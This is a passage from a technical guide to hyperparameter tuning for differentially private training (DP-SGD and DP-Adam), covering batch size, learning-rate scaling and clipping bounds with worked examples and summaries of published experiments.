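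The best training length and learning rate followed different patterns for small and large batches. For small batches, the best number of epochs stayed roughly constant as the batch grew, so the number of steps fell, and the best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size. For large batches, the best learning rate stayed constant and the best number of steps stayed roughly constant, so doubling the batch also doubled the epochs and the computation. When computation is limited, De and colleagues recommend a batch size near the transition between these patterns, about 2,048 for this dataset and network.

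Accuracy kept improving during the second stage. Privacy noise cannot fully explain this, because at σ = 3 it is already within 3% of its limit for that number of steps. The remaining gain may come from lower sampling noise, which would mean that sampling matters more than the comparison of lengths suggests.

Large batches take much less computation when only the last layer of a pretrained network is trained, because the program can compute the earlier layers' output once and store it. De and colleagues used this to fine-tune an ImageNet classifier with batches of 262,144 images for 1,000 steps, about 200 passes over the data, and reached 86.7% accuracy at ε = 8. They also noticed that, with other settings fixed, the best number of steps was roughly proportional to ε. When they halved ε from 8 to 4 in another ImageNet experiment, they halved the steps too.

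### With a fixed amount of computation

Few users can increase both the batch size and the number of epochs. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size, batch size and steps. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters for up to 128,000 steps, at 18 noise-batch ratios from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁶ and also without noise. They used DP-Adam and treated each sequence of 512 tokens as one record.

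All of these runs used batches of 1,024 sequences. McKenna and colleagues assumed that the loss depends on the batch size only through σ/B, so they could use the loss from one run to predict the loss for any larger batch with the same ratio. To predict the loss for a given ε, dataset size and batch size, they used a privacy accountant to compute σ/B and then interpolated between the measured losses. This let them compare every way of dividing the same amount of computation without training a model for each one.

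The best private models were much smaller than the best non-private ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations and 100 million records, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, whereas scaling laws for ordinary training give about 10 billion. Private training worked better when the compute saved by using a smaller model went to larger batches. For ε between 1 and 10, the best private runs typically processed 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual recommendation without privacy is 20.

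Many ways of splitting the computation came within 1% of the lowest loss, so the exact split matters little, but a poor split can still waste a lot of computation. With 10 million records, a well-split run of 2 × 10¹⁸ operations matched the best of three plausible fixed configurations that used five times as many.

The loss almost stopped falling beyond a certain amount of computation. The table shows some of these saturation points and the best settings at each. The last column comes from a rule of thumb, which McKenna and colleagues take from Ponomareva and colleagues, that the benefit of a larger batch tails off at around N√(ε/T).

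| Records N | ε | Operations | Parameters | Steps T | Best batch size | N√(ε/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 6,500 | 23,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 | 102,000 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 191,000 |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 70 million | 12,000 | 740,000 | 365,000 |
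| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 903,000 |

The rule of thumb gives a batch size within a third of the best one in four of the five rows, and about half the best size in the fifth.

The limit from *Subsampling is not Magic* explains why extra computation stops helping. Once σ grows in proportion to B, larger batches no longer reduce the noise-batch ratio, which cannot fall below about √T/(μN), and more steps raise it. A larger model needs a lower ratio to be worth training because noise is added to more coordinates. For a given number of steps, lowering the limit requires a larger μ or more data. At ε = 4, the predicted loss at saturation falls from 4.62 with 1 million records to 2.81 with 10 million and 1.66 with 100 million.

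McKenna and colleagues also found that their assumption about batch size did not fully hold. They trained the smallest model with batches of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 at the same noise-batch ratio. Larger batches have less sampling noise, so they should have done at least as well. They did at the lowest noise level, but smaller batches reached a lower loss at the two higher levels. In one comparison, the training loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. Retuning the learning rate did not remove the difference, and a separate training program reproduced it. With a larger model, the difference appeared only at the highest noise level, and McKenna and colleagues have no good explanation for these results.

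Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 had similar learning curves, so the error from using 1,024 to represent much larger batches is probably modest. If anything, the predictions slightly overstate how well very large batches perform. The step counts and batch sizes in the table are interpolated estimates, and nobody trained those models at those batch sizes.

### With a fixed number of epochs

Most people who fine-tune a model can make only a limited number of passes over their data and must choose a batch size within that limit. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned image models pretrained on public images, updating only the last layer and the scale and bias of the normalisation layers, together about 0.5 to 1.5% of the parameters. Their datasets included CIFAR-100, with 50,000 images, and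 SUN397, with about 87,000 photographs of scenes. They tried batch sizes from 256 to the full dataset and tuned the learning rate and clipping bound separately for each.

Ponomareva and colleagues' method fails in this setting. At fixed epochs, the noise in the averaged gradient keeps falling as the batch grows, so the plot never levels off and the method always selects the full dataset as the batch. But accuracy peaked at smaller batches. Training for eight epochs with full-dataset batches gives only eight updates.

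Rehn and colleagues found that the cumulative noise σ√T was a better predictor of the best batch size, if the run had enough steps. Their rule is to use the smallest batch that keeps σ√T near its minimum, with a lower limit on the number of steps. That limit was about 20 steps on CIFAR-100 and differed for SUN397.

A short calculation shows why σ√T is a sensible measure. Suppose the average clipped gradient keeps the same direction and length g throughout training. After T steps, it has moved the model a distance of ηTg. The noise has a standard deviation of ησC/B in each coordinate at each step, and independent noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it adds up to ησC√T/B. Dividing the noise by the distance moved cancels the learning rate. Since BT = EN, the result is

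σ√T · C/(ENg).

When the number of epochs is fixed, σ√T is the only part that depends on the batch size. The rule also needs a minimum number of steps, because real gradients change direction as the model learns and a run with very few steps can't adjust to those changes.

### Why tight privacy favours smaller batches

At fixed epochs, the approximate formula for μ gives

σ√T ≈ (E/μ) · f(σ),

with the same f(σ) as in the table above. The cumulative noise is therefore within about 7% of its minimum once σ reaches 2. Solving for the batch size at which this happens gives

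B ≈ 3.5 · μ²N/E.

A smaller ε means a smaller μ, so the cumulative noise levels off at a smaller batch size. Beyond that point, increasing the batch size reduces the number of steps but barely reduces the noise. For 50,000 images and eight epochs at δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 1 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.27, and the formula gives a batch size of about 1,600. At ε = 8, μ is about 1.67 and the formula gives 61,000, which is more than the whole dataset. The cumulative noise therefore keeps falling up to the largest possible batch, and the limit on batch size comes from the minimum number of steps. If training needs at least 20 steps, the batch size can be at most 20,000.

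According to Rehn and colleagues, using more epochs affects the best batch size in two opposing ways. It makes the cumulative noise level off at a smaller batch, as the formula also shows, but it lets training with a larger batch reach the minimum number of steps. In their experiments the second effect was stronger, and the best batch size grew with the number of epochs, most steeply when there were few epochs.

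McKenna and colleagues report the opposite trend. For a given small amount of computation, the best batch was slightly larger for small ε than for large ε. The two results probably describe different parts of the same curve. With 10¹⁹ operations and 100 million records, a model of 20 million parameters makes fewer than two passes over the data, so its cumulative noise is far from levelling off. A larger batch still reduces the noise meaningfully there, which matters more when privacy is tight. McKenna and colleagues could also shrink the model to free up computation for a larger batch, while Rehn and colleagues kept the model fixed. At the saturation points in the table, where computation is no longer scarce, the best batch grows with ε, as Rehn and colleagues found.

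### Checking the rule on other runs

Gaponov and colleagues also fixed the number of epochs and retuned the learning rate for each batch size, so their experiments offer an independent test of the rule. On CIFAR-10, with 80 epochs at ε = 8, their values of σ and T give a cumulative noise of 93 for a batch of 256, 67 for 1,024, 56 for 5,000 and 52 for 25,000. The smallest batch within 7% of the lowest noise is 5,000. Test loss was lowest at batches of 5,000 to 10,000, as the rule predicts, and the formula for B gives about 6,000. Without privacy, the same network did best with batches of 256 or fewer.

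Their language model, trained from scratch for one epoch, behaved differently. The table gives the best loss for each batch size, from single runs. The fourth column is the typical length of the noise in the averaged gradient, divided by the clipping bound C.

| Batch size | Steps | σ√T | Noise length / C | Loss, DP-SGD | Loss, DP-Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4,578 | 27 | 17 | 6.84 | 6.87 |
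| 512 | 1,144 | 15 | 4.7 | 6.62 | 6.49 |
| 1,024 | 572 | 11 | 2.4 | 6.55 | 6.33 |
| 2,048 | 286 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 6.68 | 6.36 |
| 4,096 | 143 | 6.2 | 0.69 | 7.04 | 6.56 |
| 16,384 | 36 | 3.6 | 0.20 | 8.02 | 7.13 |

Here the cumulative noise never levels off, so under the rule the minimum number of steps determines the batch size. Judging by the losses, that minimum is several hundred steps, far more than the 20 that sufficed on CIFAR-100. The difference is plausible because a pretrained image model needs only small adjustments, while this language model starts from random parameters. The minimum also depends on the optimiser. One of the four that Gaponov and colleagues tried did best with batches of 4,096 and only 143 steps.

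The rule therefore predicted the right batch size where the cumulative noise levelled off. Otherwise, the right batch size depended on a minimum number of steps, which has to come from experience with similar tasks because no formula gives it.

### Two recommendations for small batches

Abadi and colleagues suggested a batch size of about √N. For CIFAR-10 that is 224, less than a twentieth of the best batch sizes in Gaponov and colleagues' runs. For the language model it is about 770, which happens to be close to the best value. The rule doesn't depend on ε or the number of epochs, so it cannot be right in general.

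Some of the difference arises because Abadi and colleagues fixed σ and trained until the budget ran out. Under the approximation μ ≈ q√T/σ, doubling the batch size at a fixed σ and budget cuts the number of steps to a quarter and the number of epochs to half. This disadvantage for large batches disappears when σ rises with the batch size.

*NanoBatch Privacy* (2021), a study of private training on Graphcore's processors, reported an even smaller optimal batch size on CIFAR-10, about 32. This is hard to reconcile with the later results. In Gaponov and colleagues' runs, a batch of 64 already had noise 13 times as long as the clipping bound, and it gave worse models than batches of several thousand. Keeping σ or the learning rate the same for every batch size could produce such a small optimum, but that batch size would not carry over to a run that retunes both for a target ε.

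### A procedure

The following steps assume that ε, δ and the dataset are already fixed.

1. Decide how many epochs the available computation allows. Memory need not limit the batch size, because the program can process a large batch in small groups, add up their clipped gradients and add the noise once.
2. List batch sizes from 256 upwards, doubling each time. Use the accountant to find σ for each, and calculate T = EN/B and σ√T.
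3. Find the smallest batch whose σ√T is within 5 to 10% of the lowest value on the list. It will usually have a σ of around 2.
4. Check the number of steps at that batch size. About 20 can be enough for fine-tuning part of a strong pretrained model, while training from scratch may need several hundred or more. If the run has too few steps, or if σ√T never levels off, take the largest batch that leaves enough of them.
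5. Train with that batch, with half of it and with twice as many examples, and retune the learning rate each time. These trials have a privacy cost of their own.
6. If computation is left over, add epochs at the chosen batch size until accuracy stops improving. After that, increase the batch and the number of epochs together.

For 50,000 images, eight epochs and ε = 1, the approximate formula gives σ√T ≈ 39 at a batch size of 256, 33 at 1,024, 31 at 2,048 and 30 at 16,384. Step 3 then leads to a batch size of 1,024 or 2,048, which leaves about 390 or 195 steps. At ε = 8, step 4 would determine the choice instead, and the first batch size to try would be 16,384, with 24 steps. Someone who kept the old batch size when switching between these budgets would start with a value about ten times too small or too large. Rehn and colleagues found that no single batch size did best at all privacy levels,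 and they warn against reusing one across budgets.

### Signs of a batch that is too small or too large

A batch is probably too small if σ is below 1 and the run has thousands of steps. Another sign is privacy noise with a norm much larger than the clipping bound C. The ratio of that norm to C is σ√d/B, which was between 0.4 and 2.4 for the best batches in Gaponov and colleagues' two tasks. This range may not carry over to fine-tuning, where d is much smaller. When noise dominates, the loss also falls very little and the choice of optimiser hardly matters. In the language-model runs with batches of 128 and 256, the final losses of DP-SGD, DP-Adam and a third optimiser were within 0.09 of one another, although they differed by about 2 without privacy.

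If the batch is too large, the run has only a few dozen steps and the loss is still falling quickly when training ends. Adding epochs then improves the model, even though σ has to rise to keep ε fixed. Differences between optimisers widen again, to 0.89 for the same three at a batch size of 16,384. Training accuracy is low whether the batch is too small or too large, so it doesn't show which way to change the batch size. Halving the batch at the same ε and number of epochs, with the learning rate retuned, is a more direct test.

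## Choosing a learning rate to suit the clipping, the noise and the batch

The learning rate η does not affect ε, but it determines how far the model moves in the steps the budget allows and how much noise the model accumulates. Its best value depends on the clipping bound C, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps T, so a learning rate that suited one run can work badly in another with the same ε. We can explain most of these dependencies by adding up the signal and the noise over a whole run.

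### Signal and noise over a whole run

In a single step, η multiplies the entire noisy gradient, so doubling it doubles both the useful movement and the noise and leaves their ratio unchanged. Over T steps, an averaged gradient with a steady direction and length g moves the model by ηTg, while the noise in each coordinate adds up to only ησC√T/B, by the same calculation that gives the cumulative noise σ√T.

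Many small steps can therefore cover a given distance with less noise than a few large ones. Suppose the model has to move 10 units, g is 1 and the noise on the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of 1. Ten steps at η = 1 cover the distance and add noise of about 3.2, while a hundred steps at η = 0.1 cover it and add noise of 1.

At a fixed ε, extra steps require a larger σ. When σ is already large, it grows as √T, which cancels the gain from the extra steps. Adding steps therefore can't replace choosing a suitable η, which has to be high enough for the model to cover the distance it needs to in the steps available.

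### An example with one parameter

A model with a single parameter θ and loss ½θ² shows both ways of getting η wrong. The gradient is θ itself, the minimum is at 0, and there is no clipping. Training starts at θ = 10 and takes 100 steps, each with noise z of standard deviation 1:

θ_new = θ − η(θ + z) = (1 − η)θ − ηz.

Each step multiplies the expected value of θ by 1 − η, so after T steps it is 10(1 − η)^T. Each step also multiplies the existing variance by (1 − η)² and adds η². Summing this series gives a final variance of

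η · (1 − (1 − η)^(2T)) / (2 − η).

The mean squared error is the square of the remaining distance plus this variance.

| η | Remaining distance, squared | Variance from noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.4 | 0.004 | 13.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The best learning rate is near η = 0.052. At 0.01 the run ends before the model reaches the minimum, while at 0.5 the model gets there early and the noise keeps moving it around for the remaining steps. Without noise, every learning rate from 0.1 to 1.9 would end almost exactly at the minimum, and above 2 each step would end farther from the minimum than it started.

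Noise therefore lowers the best learning rate. Tramèr and Boneh (2020) observed this in image classifiers in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a near-optimal learning rate was 16 times lower with noise than without it, even though they clipped gradients to the same length in both cases.

The number of steps matters about as much. Doubling the steps from 100 to 200, with the same noise per step, lowers the best η in the one-parameter example from 0.052 to 0.028. The product ηT hardly changes, because the parameter has to move the same distance.

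### The learning rate and the clipping bound as one setting

If clipping shortens every gradient in the batch, each one enters the sum with length exactly C, and the noise is also proportional to C. Halving C then halves the whole noisy gradient, and doubling η restores the original update, so the update depends on the two settings only through their product, ηC.

Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, found this pattern when they trained an 18-layer image classifier with many combinations of η and C. The best combinations had a constant ηC. Without noise, accuracy was highest for any C above 10, where clipping had no effect. With noise, the best values of C were all below 10. Below some threshold, a wide range of values of C worked equally well, provided that η rose as C fell.

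The exchange did not hold at the extremes, where a very small C with a very large η gave lower accuracy and less stable training. A likely reason is that gradients normally get shorter as the model improves, which makes the steps shorter too. With a tiny C, even short gradients are still clipped to length C, so the steps stay large. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommend keeping C close to the threshold.

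Changing C without changing η is a common way to spoil a run. Bu and colleagues reproduced the ImageNet experiments and found that doubling C could reduce accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it could reduce accuracy to 0.1%, which is what guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes.

They also proved that the exchange is exact if the program rescales every gradient to the same length and divides any weight decay (a small pull of the parameters towards zero) by C. DP-SGD then depends on η and C only through their product. Ordinary clipping leaves short gradients unchanged, so the exchange is only approximate, and its accuracy depends on the task. In private fine-tuning of the language model GPT-2 to generate text, Bu and colleagues found that clipping shortened every gradient at every step. In three sentence-classification tasks, it shortened an average of between 20% and 60% of the gradients.

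A normalised form of the update keeps the two settings apart. It divides each clipped gradient by C and leaves C out of the noise:

θ_new = θ_old − (η_norm/B) · (Σ gᵢ / max(C, ‖gᵢ‖) + σξ),

where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Rehn and colleagues, who used this form in their experiments, show that it produces the same updates as the standard one when η_norm = ηC. The privacy guarantee is also the same. Its advantage is that changing C no longer changes the size of the noise or of the clipped gradients, so the best η_norm moves much less when someone tries a new C.

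### What the clipping bound changes by itself

In the normalised form, C controls only how much the short gradients count relative to the long ones. The three gradients in the first section's worked example had lengths 5, 0.5 and 2. The table shows the length each would have in the sum.

| C | Gradient of length 5 | Gradient of length 0.5 | Gradient of length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
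| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The noise is the same in every row. With C = 0.1, an example the model already handles well, and which therefore has a small gradient, has as much influence as one it gets badly wrong. With C = 5, the gradients keep their true proportions, but their sum is smaller relative to the noise than with C = 0.1.

Rehn and colleagues often found that the best C was larger under tighter privacy. Earlier theory had pointed to a smaller C, as the greater noise might suggest. On SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs, the best C for a small pretrained model was larger at small ε than at large ε. At the same ε, the best C was also larger for a weaker pretrained model than for a stronger one.

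Their explanation starts from a theorem about the C that minimises the expected squared difference between the noisy clipped sum and the true sum of the gradients in a batch. That value satisfies

C* = (U · G) / (U · U + σ²d),

where G is the sum of all gradients longer than C*, U is the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1, and d is the number of trained parameters. More noise increases the denominator and lowers C*. Longer gradients increase the numerator and raise it.

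If all B gradients in the batch point the same way and have length m, the formula becomes C* = m / (1 + σ²d/B²). With B = 1,000 and d = 100,000, C* is 0.91m at σ = 1 and 0.38m at σ = 4. But if the extra noise also leaves the model worse at its task, so that gradients stay three times as long, C* at σ = 4 is about 1.15m, which is higher than at σ = 1. Rehn and colleagues found that gradient lengths after training did shift strongly upwards as ε fell.

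The theorem explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts a value. It evaluates the noisy gradient at a fixed scale, but retuning η can undo any change of scale. In the example with identical gradients, every C up to m gives the same signal-to-noise ratio, so the choice of C would not matter after retuning η. The effect on hard examples remains after retuning, and the experiments show it directly. On SUN397 with tight privacy, C = 0.1 gave slightly better results than C = 1 on the easy classes and much worse ones on the hard classes. C = 42 slightly worsened results on the easy classes and substantially improved them on the hardest ones.

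Rehn and colleagues compared a tuned C with automatic clipping, tuning the learning rate and batch size for both, and found a modest overall difference in accuracy. Automatic clipping, introduced by Bu and colleagues, scales all gradients to nearly the same length, so it behaves like a very small C.

| Dataset | ε | Automatic clipping | Tuned C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.5 | 40.3% | 43.0% |
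| SUN397 | 8 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Cassava (plant diseases) | 0.5 | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Cassava (plant diseases) | 8 | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 84.6% | 84.7% |

The figures are averages over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Tuning C separately gained about 3 percentage points when the privacy budget was small and the classes were imbalanced, and almost nothing on the balanced CIFAR-100. A fixed small C is a reasonable default for easy tasks, but a larger C is also worth trying when ε is small and some classes are hard or rare.

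### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

When ε and the number of epochs E are fixed, a larger batch means fewer steps. The total signal ηTg is then ηENg/B, which stays the same only if η grows in proportion to B. The total noise can be written as

(η/B) · C · σ√T.

Scaling η in proportion to B keeps the first factor constant. The last factor, the cumulative noise σ√T, is nearly the same for all batch sizes once σ is about 2 or more. With this scaling, a larger batch therefore leaves both totals almost unchanged.

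In the earlier example with 50,000 records and ten epochs, raising the batch size from 500 to 5,000 at the same privacy budget raises σ from 1 to 2.51.

| | B = 500 | B = 5,000, same η | B = 5,000, ten times η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Total signal, in units of the original ηg | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total noise, in units of the original ηC | 0.063 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

The model covers only a tenth of the distance at the old learning rate, but at ten times that rate it covers the full distance and collects about 20% less noise than before. The remaining gain comes from the small-σ correction, which was still noticeable at σ = 1.

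The one-parameter example behaves the same way. A batch ten times as large leaves ten steps instead of 100, and if σ grows as √B, the noise variance per step falls to a tenth. With the old learning rate of 0.052, the mean squared error is 34. At 0.52, it is 0.035, close to the original run's 0.029. Another tenfold increase in batch size leaves a single step, for which linear scaling gives η = 5.2. That step takes the model from 10 to about −42. Linear scaling works only while η is small enough that steps don't overshoot.

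### Early tests of linear scaling

Van der Veen, Bloem and colleagues provided the first clear evidence in *Three Tools for Practical Differential Privacy* (2018). They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs at ε = 20. They started with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, and multiplied both by the same factor.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
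| 128 | 0.01 | 61.6% |
| 512 | 0.04 | 64.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.08 | 66.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 47.2% |

Accuracy rose with scaling, but without it the larger batch, which should have helped, lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. This fits the calculation, because van der Veen and colleagues used a σ of about 0.72 with batches of 128, and at such a low σ the cumulative noise still falls as the batch grows. Their ε of 20 is a very weak privacy guarantee, so the experiment provides little evidence about runs in which noise is the main obstacle.

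Tramèr and Boneh derived the rule and tested it at ε = 3. They compared k steps with batch size B and learning rate η to one step with batch size kB and learning rate kη. If σ grows as the square root of the batch size, the larger step contains as much noise as the k smaller ones together. The signals also match if the gradients barely change during those k steps. In their experiments, they chose the best learning rate for batches of 512 and scaled it up for batches of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. The learning curves for the four batch sizes were nearly identical on each of three image datasets.

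They concluded that one can fix the batch size and tune only the learning rate. This is sound advice for the batch sizes they tested, but not for much smaller or larger ones.

### Where linear scaling fails

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found that linear scaling breaks down at small batches. They fine-tuned GPT-2 at ε = 3 to turn tables of restaurant data into sentences, and varied the learning rate and batch size together at a fixed number of epochs. Large batches with large learning rates did much better than small batches with small ones, although linear scaling predicts that the two should do equally well. The best runs scored about 62 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts. People usually fine-tune language models without privacy using small batches and small learning rates, so copying those settings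 into a private run starts it with the combination that did worst in these experiments.

The cause is the small-σ regime described earlier, in which σ is higher than the square-root rule predicts. Li and colleagues calculated that it begins when the sampling rate q falls below about 1/256. For 50,000 records, 50 epochs and ε = 3, that corresponds to a batch of 195. At that batch size, the approximate formula for μ gives σ ≈ 0.88 and cumulative noise about 43% above its limit. A smaller batch would increase the noise further, and no learning rate can remove it. The use of DP-Adam in these runs may also have contributed to the mismatch, because it follows a different scaling rule.

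Kurakin and colleagues tried scaling the learning rate with the batch size on ImageNet and reported that it did not seem to work. They trained for ten epochs with learning rates from 4 to 64, and 16 was the best or close to the best at every batch size. However, they did not hold the privacy budget fixed. They raised σ in proportion to B, which kept the noise in the averaged gradient the same at every batch size, and this noise was so small that ε was about 10⁹ for batches of 1,024. With almost no noise, overshooting limits the learning rate, and batch size does little to change that limit. A learning rate of 16 was probably already close to it. Accuracy after ten epochs therefore fell from 56% with batches of 1,024 to 5.8% with batches of 16,384, as the number of steps dropped from about 12,500 to under 800.

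When Kurakin and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed instead, a learning rate of 16 worked at every batch size. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58% as the batch grew from 1,024 to 65,536 images and training lengthened from 10 to 640 epochs. This also explains why De and colleagues found that the best learning rate stops growing at large batches, since the best number of steps had stopped falling too. The learning rate should therefore be chosen to preserve ηT, the learning rate times the number of steps. Scaling η linearly with the batch size B is the special case in which the number of epochs is fixed.

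### Square-root scaling for DP-Adam

Adam in effect divides each coordinate of the gradient by its typical size. When noise dominates a private run, that size is about σC/B, the standard deviation of the noise. Each coordinate of the update then has noise with a standard deviation close to η, whatever σ, C and B are, plus a signal of about η · gB/(σC), where g now means one coordinate of the averaged gradient.

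Over T steps, the noise adds up to η√T. At fixed epochs, T is proportional to 1/B, so this total stays constant if η grows as √B. The total signal is η · ENg/(σC), which also stays constant if η and σ both grow as √B. Going from batches of 500 to 5,000 therefore calls for about 3.2 times the learning rate with DP-Adam, compared with ten times with DP-SGD. These formulas leave out Adam's averaging of past gradients, which does not change the scaling if the run is much longer than the averaging window.

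Rehn and colleagues report that the best learning rate in their DP-Adam runs often scaled with √B, a rule already known from training without privacy. They mention this in passing and do not give the exceptions, so a sweep is still needed, but the rule is a good starting point for it.

The same division removes C from the updates of Adam and similar optimisers, as Bu and colleagues prove for the case where every gradient is rescaled to length C. In the GPT-2 experiments, changing C among small values made almost no difference to DP-Adam at any learning rate. Lowering C therefore requires no change to η in DP-Adam, whereas in DP-SGD it requires a higher η.

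### Changing the privacy budget

The most recent theory of how the best learning rate changes with ε comes from Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026). In *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, they approximate private training by a stochastic differential equation, a continuous-time model of a process with random noise. They analyse DP-SGD and DP-SignSGD, which uses only the sign of each coordinate of the noisy gradient. DP-SignSGD is rarely used in practice, but it is a simpler stand-in for DP-Adam.

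Their bound for DP-SGD has two parts that depend on η. One falls as 1/(ηT), because a model that has moved further has less left to learn. The other grows as η times the variance of the noise. The sum is smallest when η is proportional to 1/(s√T), where s = σC/B is the noise on the averaged gradient. Substituting σ ≈ q√T/μ gives

η ∝ μN / (CT).

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues state the result with ε in place of μ, which is nearly equivalent for small ε. The best learning rate for DP-SGD is thus proportional to the privacy budget. The formula also gives the rules above that the best η is inversely proportional to C, proportional to B when the number of epochs is fixed, and independent of B when the number of steps is fixed. It applies only when privacy noise dominates; otherwise, the best η does not depend on ε.

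For DP-SignSGD, the best learning rate is proportional to 1/√T and does not depend on ε. Since T = EN/B, it is proportional to √B when E and N are fixed, which is the square-root rule for batch size.

In experiments with logistic regression on film reviews and Stack Overflow questions, the best η for DP-SGD fell in proportion to ε, while the best η for DP-SignSGD and DP-Adam hardly changed. At small ε, DP-SGD did much worse than the other two when the grid of learning rates did not go low enough, but it caught up when Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues extended the grid. They suggest that fixed grids also explain why several earlier papers found that DP-SGD deteriorated faster than adaptive optimisers under strict privacy.

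If η stays fixed as ε is lowered, the excess loss at the end of training grows as 1/ε² for DP-SGD but as 1/ε for DP-SignSGD. The one-parameter example shows why. With noise of standard deviation s, the final variance under DP-SGD is about ηs²/2. An adaptive optimiser divides the update by s, which is the same as lowering the learning rate to η/s, so the variance becomes about ηs/2. This also slows training, because the useful part of each update shrinks by the same factor. As ε fell in the experiments, DP-SGD kept its speed until it diverged, while DP-SignSGD and DP-Adam slowed down but never diverged.

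The proportional rule comes from minimising an upper bound on the size of the gradient, and it does not fit some problems. In the one-parameter example, ten times as much noise lowers the best learning rate only from 0.052 to about 0.03. Cutting it to 0.0052, in line with the rule, gives a mean squared error of 35 instead of 1.7, because the model no longer reaches the minimum. The rule suits runs in which noise is the main danger and further movement would bring only slow gains, but not runs in which the model still has a definite distance to cover.

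The finding that tuned DP-SGD and tuned DP-Adam perform about equally may not generalise either. In Gaponov and colleagues' language-model runs, DP-Adam's best loss was clearly lower than DP-SGD's. Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate should help most when layers have very different gradient sizes, which is not the case in a logistic regression.

### A tuning procedure

The following steps assume that the batch size, the number of epochs and σ are already set.

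1. Fix C at a small value. Published runs often use 0.1 or 1, and these usually clip a large share of the gradients. If the software offers the normalised update, use it.
2. Choose a starting value for η. If an earlier private run with DP-SGD is available, multiply its η by the old number of steps divided by the new, by the new μ divided by the old, and by the old C divided by the new. The last factor drops out in the normalised form. For DP-Adam, multiply only by the square root of the ratio of steps.
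3. If only a non-private learning rate is available, and it comes from SGD with the same clipping, start at about a tenth of it.
4. Train with η at the starting value and at several values above and below it, each twice the one before. If the best result is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
5. If ε is small, or if accuracy on rare or difficult classes matters, repeat the sweep with C five to ten times as large. In the standard form of DP-SGD, divide η by the same factor.

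For example, suppose a DP-SGD run at ε = 8 worked well with η = 0.5 and batches of 500, and the next run will use ε = 4 and batches of 2,000 for the same number of epochs. The number of steps falls to a quarter, which multiplies η by 4. At δ = 10⁻⁵, μ falls from 1.67 to 0.925, which multiplies η by 0.55. The starting value is therefore about 1.1. The sweep should also include 2, because the best η does not always change with the budget. With DP-Adam, a previous value of 0.001 would become 0.002.

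To choose the clipping norm C, Kurakin and colleagues take a good non-private learning rate, train with clipping but no noise, and find the smallest C that leaves accuracy almost unchanged. They then fix that C, add the noise and sweep the learning rate η. Rehn and colleagues object that this works only when the noise changes the gradients little, which is not the case under tight privacy. The noiseless runs would also need public data, because DP-SGD without noise gives no privacy guarantee.

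The right starting value also depends on two details of the software. If the code sums the gradients without dividing by B, the step already grows linearly with the batch, so raising η in proportion to B would apply linear scaling twice. Momentum also enlarges the effective step, because it adds a decaying sum of past updates to each new one. At the usual setting of 0.9, each gradient eventually moves the model ten times as far as it would without momentum, so an η taken from a run with momentum is about ten times too low for a run without it.

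### Signs of a learning rate that is too low or too high

When η is too low, the loss falls smoothly and is still falling when the privacy budget runs out. A run with too large a batch looks similar because it ends after too few steps. Doubling η at the same batch size distinguishes the two cases. If the loss improves, η was too low. If training becomes unstable before the loss improves, the run needs more steps and therefore a smaller batch or more epochs.

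A rough calculation before training can rule out learning rates that are too low. The averaged clipped gradient is rarely longer than C, so without momentum, and ignoring the noise, T steps of DP-SGD cannot move the model much further than ηCT. If a similar model trained on public data ended at a distance of 20 from its starting point, a private run with C = 1 and 500 steps needs η of at least 0.04 to move as far. It will usually need several times that, because the gradients in a batch point in different directions and partly cancel.

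When η is too high, the loss typically drops quickly and then levels off too early, fluctuates or climbs again. More epochs do not help, but with a lower η the loss levels off at a lower value. In the one-parameter example with η = 0.5, the error reaches 0.33 within ten steps and stays there for the other 90.

Comparing runs with and without noise shows more clearly whether noise or small steps are limiting training. Tramèr and Boneh did this at a low and a high learning rate with the same clipping. At the high rate, the noiseless run learned fast and the noisy one did far worse, so noise was limiting training and η had to be lowered. At the low rate, the two learning curves were similar, so noise was doing little harm and only the small steps were limiting training. A public dataset of similar size and difficulty is enough for this test, since σ does not depend on what the records contain.

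## Deciding which settings to tune first

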